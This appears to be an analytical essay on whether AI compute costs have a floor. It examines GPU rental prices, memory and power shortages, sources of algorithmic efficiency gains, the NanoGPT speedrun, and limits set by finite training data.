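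The rent stays high only if demand keeps growing faster than supply, or if builders run short of something they cannot quickly replace, such as power, memory, factory capacity or land they are allowed to build on. Whoever owns the scarce input collects most of the extra money. If powered buildings are scarce, for example, chips waiting for electricity earn nothing, and the buildings' owners can charge more.

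Market power can keep prices high even without a physical shortage. A seller with few rivals can charge more than its costs or build less than it could. Nvidia's markup already accounts for almost 80 cents of the $2 above. Competition from other chips might remove that markup, but building new data centres does not.

### Rents in 2025 and 2026

H100 rents rose after Nvidia's Blackwell chips arrived, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which tracks rental contracts through a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected rents to fall because the new chips are cheaper to use. By spring 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left.

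Other sources show the same direction. The Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports figures from the data firm Silicon Data, and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* gives the list prices of Nebius, which rents out AI chips.

| Measure | Chip | Earlier hourly rent | Later hourly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | H100 | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
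| Silicon Data | H100 | Just under $2 (January 2026) | Nearly $3 (August 2026) |
| Silicon Data | B200 | Just under $5 (January 2026) | $5.50 to $5.80 (August 2026) |
| Nebius, on demand | H100 | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 (October 2026) |
| Nebius, on demand | B200 | $7.15 (September 2026) | $8.50 (October 2026) |

It is more certain that rents rose than by how much. On-demand rents are higher than contract rents because the provider has to cover the hours when a chip sits unrented, and advertised prices can differ from what customers pay. In mid-October, an index of actual H100 transactions was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For the B200, Silicon Data's figures imply a rise of less than 20% between January and August, whereas the venture capital firm Andreessen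 Horowitz, using data from Ornn, reported a rise of 120% between January and October. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives Ornn's other increases as 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100.

The price increase for old chips is the clearest sign of scarcity. Expensive memory raises the cost of making new chips, but not the cost of an H100 made in 2023. New chips also rent for far more than their costs seem to explain. A fivefold rise in the cost of a B200's memory would add about 32 cents an hour before any markup, which is little of the gap between the chip's hourly cost of $2 and its rent of $5.50 or more. Idle hours, staff and higher server prices explain some of the rest.

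SemiAnalysis argues that rents could rise much further because users get 5 to 10 times as much value from AI tools as they pay for them. That figure is a judgement based partly on its own use of the tools, and SemiAnalysis helps arrange chip rentals. The figure is also a poor basis for predicting rents, because they depend on the least valuable work that still gets a chip, not the average user's return. Rents can fall even during a general shortage. Ornn's H100 measure peaked at $2.94 on 25 May and then fell by 3% to 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows*.

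### How long could memory and power stay scarce?

The three makers of high-bandwidth memory, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, also make about 90% of the world's DRAM, the main working memory of computers. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* reports that AI data centres were on course to take about 70% of the supply in 2026. High-bandwidth memory uses the same wafers as ordinary DRAM and sells for about 30% more, so manufacturers have moved production towards it.

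The shortage also reduced the supply of computing indirectly. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of DRAM were on track to reach, in the first quarter of 2026, four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than the memory had cost them. As a result, some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned new clusters, which made existing chips even more valuable.

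The memory manufacturers expect a long shortage. Samsung said it would get worse in 2027 and last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Micron also expects a tighter market through 2028 and has committed most of the next year's supply (Swain, 2026, *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says*). SK Hynix expects demand to exceed capacity until 2030, when it is due to open a new $13 billion plant. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was more than seven times that of a year earlier (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*).

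Companies earning such profits have reason to make customers fear a shortage. The research firm TrendForce expects memory prices to stabilise in mid-to-late 2027 and fall in 2028, when new factories open. Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* adds that the head of the computer maker Acer has accused memory makers of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins. The market research firm IDC (2026) attributes the shortage mainly to AI demand, but also to "deliberate supply discipline" by producers that put profit ahead of volume. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July investors were already worried that record spending might lead to oversupply.

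Both sides' forecasts allow for memory to stay scarce until at least mid-2027. A shortage lasting past 2030 is much less certain, because demand would have to outgrow the output of several new factories. Samsung is moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts, which shows that its customers take the risk of a long shortage seriously. But guaranteed sales also make it safer for a manufacturer to expand, and the contracts leave less memory for buyers too small to sign one.

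Power could be a longer-lasting limit. S&P Global Energy cites an estimate that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the AI servers that manufacturers are expected to ship, enough for about 33 million GB200 chips. The price of electricity is unlikely to stop this expansion. If electricity cost five times as much, a chip-hour would cost only 48 cents more, which an operator collecting $5.50 per chip-hour could afford.

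Operators can still run short of generating equipment, grid connections or permission to build. SemiAnalysis reported sharp price rises for gas turbines and data-centre space, and Tom's Hardware reported that data-centre measures lost heavily in the November 2026 US midterms. If public opposition led to fewer data centres being built, the memory shortage would ease, but chips already connected to power would become more valuable.

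### Why cheaper computing can raise total spending

Total spending is price multiplied by quantity, so when the price falls, spending rises if quantity grows by a larger factor. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of demand, e. If e is constant:

> new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − e)

If the price falls to a tenth of its starting level and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, use grows 3.2-fold and spending drops by about two-thirds. If the elasticity is 1.5, use grows 32-fold and spending more than triples. The second outcome, often called the Jevons effect, can raise the rent on a chip even while each answer the chip produces gets cheaper.

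Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. In November, Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress said that token prices had fallen by nearly 60% since May, that use had grown and that rents had risen for several generations of chips. IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports that some multi-year contracts for chips of the H100's generation were renewed at up to twice the original rent. After a 60% price cut, spending on tokens rises only if use grows more than 2.5-fold. Hardware purchases had followed the same pattern in 2025, when the largest AI chip designers more than doubled their spending on components while performance per dollar improved.

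Lower prices may not explain all of the growth in token use. SemiAnalysis attributes much of it to programs that write code or generate video, which became more useful as the models improved. People would have bought more tokens even at an unchanged price because the models were better. If the models improved more slowly, further price cuts might increase use much less.

### Would computing stay scarce if AI could do any job?

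In Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, given enough compute. The amount of each kind of work done is:

> work done = human labour + (compute used ÷ compute needed to replace one unit of labour)

Some work is a "bottleneck", meaning the economy cannot keep growing unless this work grows too or becomes ever more valuable. As compute expands, computers eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. From then on, a worker is worth at most as much as the compute that would replace them. If ten chips replaced a worker who costs $50 an hour, an employer could pay up to $5 an hour for each chip. If better algorithms cut the number to one, the employer could pay up to $50 an hour for that chip. Restrepo finds that the value of compute falls as it becomes abundant, but only to a positive level.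 Output then grows in proportion to compute, and almost all income goes to the owners of compute.

This is a better argument for lasting high prices than the example with $10 users, because in that example every user eventually had a chip. In Restrepo's economy, another chip always has equally valuable work to do, so rents could exceed production costs for as long as builders were expanding as fast as they could. But the model takes the growth of compute as given and leaves out the cost of making chips, so we can't use it to calculate how far rents would exceed costs.

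Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object to this assumption and argue that economists need to model how the economy produces compute, partly because gains in performance per dollar have slowed. For ordinary microprocessors, these gains fell from 48% a year in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, though AI chips have kept improving for longer. Thompson and colleagues also point out that inputs such as rare earth minerals could limit growth, and their owners would then collect some of the income that Restrepo assigns to compute. Many tasks would also still cost far more to do with AI than with people, which limits how much users would bid for chips to do them.

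Human labour could also remain scarce. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) assumes that automating physical work takes ten million times as much compute as automating mental work. In its numerical example, mental work is automated after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, and in the years between, workers receive about half of all income. The example assumes that compute grows by 22% a year, far more slowly than it has recently, so the dates are only illustrative.

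Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows that a limited number of chips does not guarantee a high rent. If people want a fixed amount of output and technology keeps improving, the existing chips become more than enough to produce it. In a version of the model where compute and other inputs matter equally, making production ten times as efficient cuts the total rent on chips to a hundredth of its previous level. The rent lasts only if total output is limited to less than people want to buy. These results are theoretical, and Song notes that the proofs were derived with help from AI tools and still need a final manual check.

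### Who would a market floor exclude?

High rents mainly exclude buyers who need many chips and have little money. At Nebius's October list price, renting a thousand B200 chips for 100 days would cost $20.4 million instead of $4.8 million, which would make the project unaffordable for many universities and small companies. The increase would hardly matter to a wealthy state or a large technology company.

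Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. At Nebius, the rent for eight B300 chips rose from $62.80 to $76 an hour. Many individuals could still afford that for an afternoon, but the increase matters much more to someone who wants to run thousands of copies of a model for months.

If the compute needed to train a given capability falls sixfold a year, a one-time doubling of rents delays someone with a fixed budget by less than five months. Rents would have to rise sixfold every year to cancel out the improvement. Between January and October 2026, that rate would have cut the compute needed to about a quarter, so training the same capability would have become about 40% cheaper even with Ornn's 120% increase in B200 rents. The true rate of improvement is very uncertain, though, and at twofold a year the cost would have risen.

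Export rules can push prices even higher for some buyers. IT之家 cites a Financial Times report that a B300 system selling for about $600,000 internationally cost 18.5 million yuan in China, or about $2.8 million. That price, 4.6 times as high, would stop many small companies but not a government that considered the project important.

Anyone who already owns chips can avoid high rents, because running them costs little more than the electricity. A company that cares about profit might still rent its chips out rather than use them for a risky project, since using them would mean giving up the rental income. A government, or a group willing to give up that income, doesn't have this reason to avoid the project.

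## Will better algorithms run out?

Nobody knows how efficient AI methods could become, and nobody has proved a useful minimum for the compute that general capability requires. Most of the efficiency gains up to 2023 that researchers can explain came from two changes, both of which help more in larger training runs. Further gains seem to take more and more research, which slows the fall in cost but doesn't stop it. Automated research could make costs fall faster again, but it wouldn't change how efficient the best possible method is.

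### Measuring a better method

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed for the same result. To measure one, researchers train models of several sizes with both the old and new methods and record how the error falls as compute grows. They then choose an error level that both methods reach and compare the compute each needs to reach it. If the old method needs 6 × 10^18 FLOP and the new one needs 2 × 10^18, the gain is 3.

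The gain can depend on where the researchers make the comparison. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore treat it as a function of scale:

> compute needed with the new method = C ÷ f(C)

C is the compute the old method needs, and f(C) is the gain at that scale. Some improvements save the same fraction of compute at every scale, while others save a larger fraction as runs get larger. For example, if f grew in proportion to C^0.2, the gain would be about 2.5 times as large for a run 100 times as large.

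### Where the gains of 2012 to 2023 came from

In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the improvements responsible. They started with ablations, swapping one part of a modern model for an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. The parts included the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and the way the network keeps its internal values in a steady range. Most swaps increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and some barely increased it.

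The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together gives 21.7, but a small model with all the tested improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that reads text in order and carries a running summary forward. Published estimates for three improvements the researchers did not test (mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens) would raise the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

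Model size could explain most of this gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error level, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. A modern transformer improved with scale at nearly the same rate as one whose main parts were returned to their 2017 versions, so the growing advantage over the LSTM came from the transformer design itself.

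The other change that matters more at scale is in how developers balance model size and training data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. The 2022 "Chinchilla" paper found that model size and data should grow together. Following the old advice wastes more compute as the budget grows, and Gundlach and colleagues used the published scaling laws to calculate how much.

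| Source of the gain, for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Gain | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that work equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The first two rows make up 88% of the total.

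These figures come from a long extrapolation. The fitted curves start at 10^16 FLOP, about a millionth of the compute in the table, so a small error in the LSTM's slope would change the figure of 352 considerably. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and few did the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000, although another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that that estimate was about ten times too high.

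A smaller experiment supports the same general picture. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at every scale gave a combined 3.5-fold gain, compared with published estimates of a 10- to 50-fold gain for the transformer at large scale. But Josephson's team sorted the improvements partly by which published models used them, without testing each one at several sizes.

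### Gains that grow with scale and the cost of a fixed capability

An improvement whose benefit grows with scale doesn't keep making an old capability cheaper. Switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed for training about 77-fold at 2017 budgets, and the saving was several times larger at 2023 budgets. The saving grew with the size of training runs and required no new discovery. For a developer who only wanted the 2017 result, it stayed at about 77-fold.

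The apparent rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use mixture of experts. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but is always twice that of ordinary transformers.

This also affects the central estimate that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, because the formula behind it assumes that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. If they save more in large runs, the estimate could be too high for small ones. It could also be too high for the future if training runs stop growing, since some of the apparent progress in methods would have come from larger budgets.

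### Do small developers gain less?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the largest developers have gained the most from better algorithms. For small training runs of 10^16 FLOP, they estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's law would bring.

This conclusion fits the slow fall in the cost of reproducing GPT-2, which was 2.5-fold a year including the gains from better chips. It also fits the prices of models on GPQA, which fell far more slowly for the weakest models than for the strongest. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by one of the researchers behind the ablations, estimates that better methods alone gave a gain of about 1.6-fold a year for models like GPT-2. The original experiments imply almost the same rate for runs of 10^18 FLOP. However, for 2019 to 2023, the experiments imply a 2.85-fold gain, while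 the follow-up implies 6.8-fold.

But a small developer can now afford more than a tiny training run. At the costs per FLOP that Denain and Wu's assumptions imply, a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP costs between $16,000 and $73,000. The estimated gain at that scale is 3,360-fold, so small developers are at a disadvantage only for improvements that need still larger runs.

Small developers can also benefit from improvements that these experiments leave out. The experiments measure how well a model predicts text, using methods available by 2023. They don't cover distillation or reasoning at length, which Gundlach and colleagues cite as worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, though inference becomes more expensive. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, described earlier, saved training compute in this way.

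DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on the more powerful H100. Josephson attributes much of the saving to techniques that work best at scale. At $2 per chip-hour, DeepSeek's run would have cost about $5.6 million, too much for most small organisations but far below the budgets of the leading developers.

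Small developers probably have a harder time discovering the biggest improvements, because a method that helps only in large runs can look useless in small ones. But once someone publishes the method, other developers don't have to repeat the search.

### A speedrun with 77 records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed error as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. It keeps the task, hardware and training data constant, so it shows how far better methods can lower the cost of one result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined 77 records set by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. The record time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

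| Date | Record |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | About 3 minutes |
| July 2025 | About 3 minutes |
| October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| March 2026 | 1 minute 26 seconds |

In the NanoGPT speedrun, the first 15-fold improvement in the record time took about eight months, and the next twofold improvement took fourteen. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contributors had already applied many optimisations when the record stalled near 3 minutes. The time halved over the eight months after July 2025, when an observer could easily have concluded that it could not fall much further.

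METR's classification suggests that progress slowed because contributors used up what others had already discovered and then had to find new ideas themselves. Ideas taken directly from existing papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and new inventions 1.6 times. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Simple changes still accounted for much of the progress. METR rates most of the ideas as shallow or moderate, and these together made training 21 times faster. The ratings are subjective, and METR used an AI model to help make them.

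Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, has said that some of these tricks are unlikely to work in larger models. Others have already carried over. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, an optimizer that came out of the speedrun. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, also credits the contest with many of the improvements behind the $73 reproduction of GPT-2.

According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, the speedrun will eventually hit a limit, but possibly only after times fall by several more factors of ten, especially if contestants are allowed to change the network's design more radically. This is a judgement, since nobody has calculated the shortest possible time.

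### Why each gain takes more research

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, expresses fishing out, the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find, in an equation:

> rate of improvement = δ × (research effort)^λ × (current technology)^(1 − β)

The constant δ sets how productive research is. The exponent λ is at most 1, and when it is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles progress because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above 0, so the same effort produces a smaller percentage improvement as technology advances. For example, developers can gain only once from removing duplicated text from their training data, or from correcting the balance between model size and data.

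Tadepalli summarises the result as an "efficiency return", the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. He estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold a year (0.92 and 0.86 in natural logarithms). Dividing the first logarithm by the second gives a return of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

The range makes a large difference over time. Ten doublings mean about a thousand times as much research as the field has done so far.

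| Efficiency return | Gain from one doubling of research | Gain from ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.4-fold | 23-fold |
| 1.07 | 2.1-fold | 1,700-fold |
| 2.52 | 5.7-fold | 39 million-fold |

The estimate is mainly about inference. Tadepalli bases it mostly on the falling cost of running open-weight models on GPQA, combined with three estimates of training efficiency. The return for training alone could be higher or lower.

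If research staff stopped growing, each doubling of total research would take twice as long as the one before. A field that had done the equivalent of ten years' work at its current size would need ten more years for the next doubling and twenty for the one after that. This slowdown wouldn't set a floor on costs, but after a few decades it might have nearly the same effect for someone waiting for a cheaper system.

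### What automated research would change

AI systems that do research can break this pattern because better algorithms let the same chips do more research. If the efficiency return is above 1, each doubling of research improves algorithms enough to more than double research again, so progress accelerates, whereas a return below 1 means progress slows. Tadepalli's figure of 1.07 is so close to 1 that it is weak evidence for either outcome.

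Efficiency alone also isn't enough. If some research tasks still need people, those tasks delay the rest, however cheaply AI does its part. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Progress accelerated under both conditions in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are noisy and come from the past.

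Neither outcome implies a ceiling. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the fishing-out equation rules out a ceiling only because its form is so simple. Subtracting a small term that grows as technology advances would make technology level off, as the brake in *GATE* does. In one scenario he finds plausible, AI speeds up research, progress then continues at a much faster but steady rate, and technology finally levels off.

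Automation would make progress level off sooner, but it wouldn't change the efficiency of the best possible method. In the earlier example based on *GATE*, algorithms could improve at most a millionfold and took 8.7 years to get halfway there on a logarithmic scale. If automated researchers did everything ten times faster, they would reach the halfway point in about ten months, and the maximum would still be a millionfold. Governments would have far less time to prepare for the same final cost. Automated researchers might also get closer to the maximum than people would, because people could stop once further gains were no longer worth the effort.

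The compute needed for experiments could limit the speed-up. Tadepalli's model includes the compute needed to run automated researchers but leaves out the compute they would use to test their ideas. If the biggest gains appear only in large training runs, automated researchers will need large runs to find them. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute could therefore slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

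Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at Forethought, disagrees. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer runs now take place at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now use hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers have. Both could be right, since leading companies may be able to avoid full-size tests while outsiders still have too little compute to find the same improvements.

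The speedrun offers some early evidence of what AI agents can do as researchers. METR found four records that credit an agent alongside a person. None contained a deep idea, but they looked much like other recent records. METR considers four too few to show a difference between people and agents. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a mistake that people had missed for months. The records don't include the agents' failed attempts or the compute they used.

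Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports how much compute its agents used. The company let two coding agents work for two weeks on a version of the speedrun contest that allows changes mainly to the optimizer and training settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs over 14,000 hours of H200 time and cut the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930, a 2% improvement. This shows that agents can find further gains on a task that people have already worked on heavily, but that even a small gain can take a lot of searching.

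### Problems with a proven limit

Mathematicians can prove that some problems take a minimum number of steps, whatever method is used. Sorting is a standard example. Ten items can be in about 3.6 million orders, and no comparison between two items is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the orders that remain. Halving 3.6 million until only one order is left takes 22 comparisons, so no method that sorts by comparing items can always succeed with fewer.

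Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced the history of algorithms for 113 textbook problems. About half had barely improved since the first algorithm for the problem appeared, while 14% had improved so much that previously impossible calculations became practical. Progress was fastest in the 1970s, when researchers found better algorithms for about a third of the known problems. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, found that this share had dropped to 7% by the 2010s.

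Liu then looked for proven limits on the same problems. For 64%, the best known algorithm already matched the limit, and for another 15% only a small gap remained. The Computing Community Consortium (2024) reports a similar figure, 65%, from a later talk. Better algorithms have therefore run out for many well-defined problems, at least for very large inputs. These comparisons ignore constant factors, so even an "optimal" algorithm might become several times faster.

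The result has limited relevance to AI. Textbook problems are unusually well studied, and 15% of the limits depend on unproven conjectures. The count also includes problems for which every exact method is probably too slow to use on large inputs. Programs often find approximate answers to these problems instead, and the answers neural networks give are also approximate.

Many of the proven limits are also very weak. For multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of a neural network's compute, the only limit Liu lists is that an algorithm must read its input. Two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices contain 2 million numbers, while the usual method performs a billion multiplications, so the proven limit does not rule out a reduction of about 500-fold. Mathematicians have found methods that need far fewer steps for enormous matrices, but Sherry and Thompson note that the overhead makes them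 impractical.

### From chess to general capability

A fixed level of skill is simpler to track in chess than in language, because chess has fixed rules and a long record of ratings. If a new program reaches an old program's rating on a slower computer, it needs less computation for the same skill. Tadepalli cites an efficiency return of 0.83 for computer chess, with a range from 0.53 to 1.12. At the central value, doubling the total research makes chess programs about 1.8 times as efficient, and returns probably diminish slightly faster than he estimates for AI.

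Elo ratings are a poor guide to whether chess programs are approaching a ceiling. As Ord explains, the Elo scale is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and 800 points means a hundred to one. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in Elo but exponentially in odds. A curve can therefore level off on one scale while continuing to rise on another. Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed rating avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how low that compute could go.

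Even in chess, mathematicians cannot easily prove the minimum computation needed to reach a given rating, because a rating depends on results against other players. Sherry and Thompson treat chess ratings separately from their textbook problems because such benchmarks lack either a mathematically defined problem or a verifiably optimal answer.

General capability is much harder to define, and nobody has found a useful lower bound on the compute needed to create it or use it. A proof would require an exact description of the task, and "can help a novice make a biological weapon" is not exact enough. A fixed test wouldn't work either, because a program that stored the answers to GPQA would get a perfect score with almost no compute. The proof would have to cover new questions, and someone would have to define which ones. The only obvious minimum is the compute needed to read the question and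 write an answer. An existing example, such as the human brain, can show that a certain amount of compute is enough, but not that it is necessary.

### Limits of a design and limits of intelligence

Several limits could stop AI progress, but only some of them would stop costs from falling. Ord first considers limits on intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn new facts and could not predict every chaotic system. But a limit on the most capable system would not necessarily stop weaker ones from getting cheaper. Even if no AI could ever forecast the weather a year ahead, a model as good as GPT-4 could still keep getting cheaper.

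Cost depends more on how much intelligence a system can get from a given amount of compute. Ord separates the ultimate limit on this efficiency from the limit of a particular approach, since even the best possible neural network might be far less efficient than some other kind of system. He makes the same distinction for hardware. Progress could also stop before reaching these limits if training data lack important information, or if the AI doing the research isn't good enough to find the next improvement.

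If transformers could become only another hundred times more efficient, the cost of a fixed capability would fall to a hundredth of its present level and stay there, as long as nothing else changed. That would be a technological floor, which a better design could remove, as the transformer removed the LSTM's. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the progress they reconstructed over eleven years to that one replacement, so developers might have to wait a long time for the next one.

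The next major design could also help most at large scale. Suppose it saved nothing on runs of 10^23 FLOP but cut the compute for a run of 10^27 FLOP a hundredfold. At the same costs per FLOP as before, the smaller run would still cost $120,000–560,000, while the larger one would fall from $1.2–5.6 billion to $12–56 million. Many more companies could then afford a capability that had been limited to the richest developers.

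## Does finite data set a minimum cost?

A shortage of training data would limit how capable models can become, but it would hardly raise the cost of matching an existing one. Developers pushing beyond today's best models may run short of human-written text within a few years. Those trying to match an existing model can download much of the text that earlier developers used and train on the outputs of finished models. Data would set a substantial minimum cost for them only if they had to pay for the text or if the capability depended on unpublished information.

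### What a fixed amount of text does

Developers track a language model's progress by its loss, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. The "Chinchilla" paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), models the loss as a sum of three terms:

> loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text can't be predicted exactly. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. If D is fixed, spending extra compute on a larger model shrinks only the second term, so this method can't reduce the loss below E + B/D^b.

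*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a published chart and found that the original coefficients fitted them poorly, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. They apply to models from 2022 that read each token once.

Suppose a developer wants a loss of 1.95, which is about equivalent to choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The table uses the corrected values, the standard estimate that training takes 6 × N × D FLOP, and a price of $2 per 10^18 FLOP.

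| Text available | Parameters needed | Training compute | Compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 trillion tokens (the cheapest mix) | 117 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | $3 million |
| 1 trillion | 325 billion | 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP | $3.9 million |
| 500 billion | 2.6 trillion | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP | $16 million |
| 400 billion | 11 trillion | 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP | $54 million |
| Under 296 billion | No size is enough | – | – |

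With fewer than 296 billion tokens, a developer can't reach the target at any budget, so the data shortage limits capability. Above that amount, the shortage raises the cost of reaching the target but doesn't set a minimum. A developer with 400 billion tokens pays 18 times as much as one with plenty of data, but if the compute needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold a year, less than two years of progress would offset that difference.

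The exact threshold is uncertain, though the original coefficients put it at about 177 billion tokens. The formula also assumes that having less text hurts small and large models equally, but *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that it hurts large models more. Using a larger model therefore compensates for missing text less than the table implies, and the costs in its lower rows are probably too low. For models trained on far more text per parameter than usual, *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) reports that coefficients fitted at typical ratios overestimate the benefit of the extra text.

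### How much text is there?

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of public human-written text. The estimate starts with about 250 billion pages in Google's index, assuming roughly 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about 4 bytes per token. The median for the indexed web is 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on after removing duplicates, but developers can use that text several times. With both adjustments, the effective stock is around 300 trillion tokens.

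The largest training datasets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, a single training run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Many developers train smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, which would bring the date forward by about a year.

By then the run would take about 5 × 10^28 FLOP and cost about $100 billion at the price used above. A follower training with 10^26 FLOP, at the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, would use only about 18 trillion tokens, or roughly 6% of the stock. The few developers who could afford the largest runs would therefore run out of text first.

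Those developers could also train on private text. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens of it, which would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. But Villalobos and colleagues doubt that this text would be as useful as its volume suggests, because much of it is low quality, several rival companies own it, and training on it would violate users' privacy. Paying people to write more would be very expensive. Ten million people typing full-time would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. The researchers expected synthetic data and better use of existing data to keep progress going.

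### Getting more out of the same text

Since then, several groups have tested how far extra compute can replace text in pre-training, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens and ignored the cost of training. With standard settings, too many passes over the text made the models memorise it and get worse at predicting new text. A penalty on large parameter values, up to 30 times as strong as usual, prevented this. The researchers then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions.

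An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size gives a factor of 5.17. Users don't have to run the whole ensemble, because distilling eight models into one the size of a single member kept 83% of the improvement.

They also continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight such models together averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. However, about half of the eight models' gain over the default settings came from smaller batches and repeated passes over the text, which the 73-billion-token run did not use.

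Saving text in this way takes a lot of compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the text, as the researchers' rule for such groups implies, training them took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times what the Chinchilla recipe would use for one pass over the same 200 million tokens. At $2 per 10^18 FLOP, the experiment costs about $270, but a $3 million run scaled up by the same factor would cost $30 billion.

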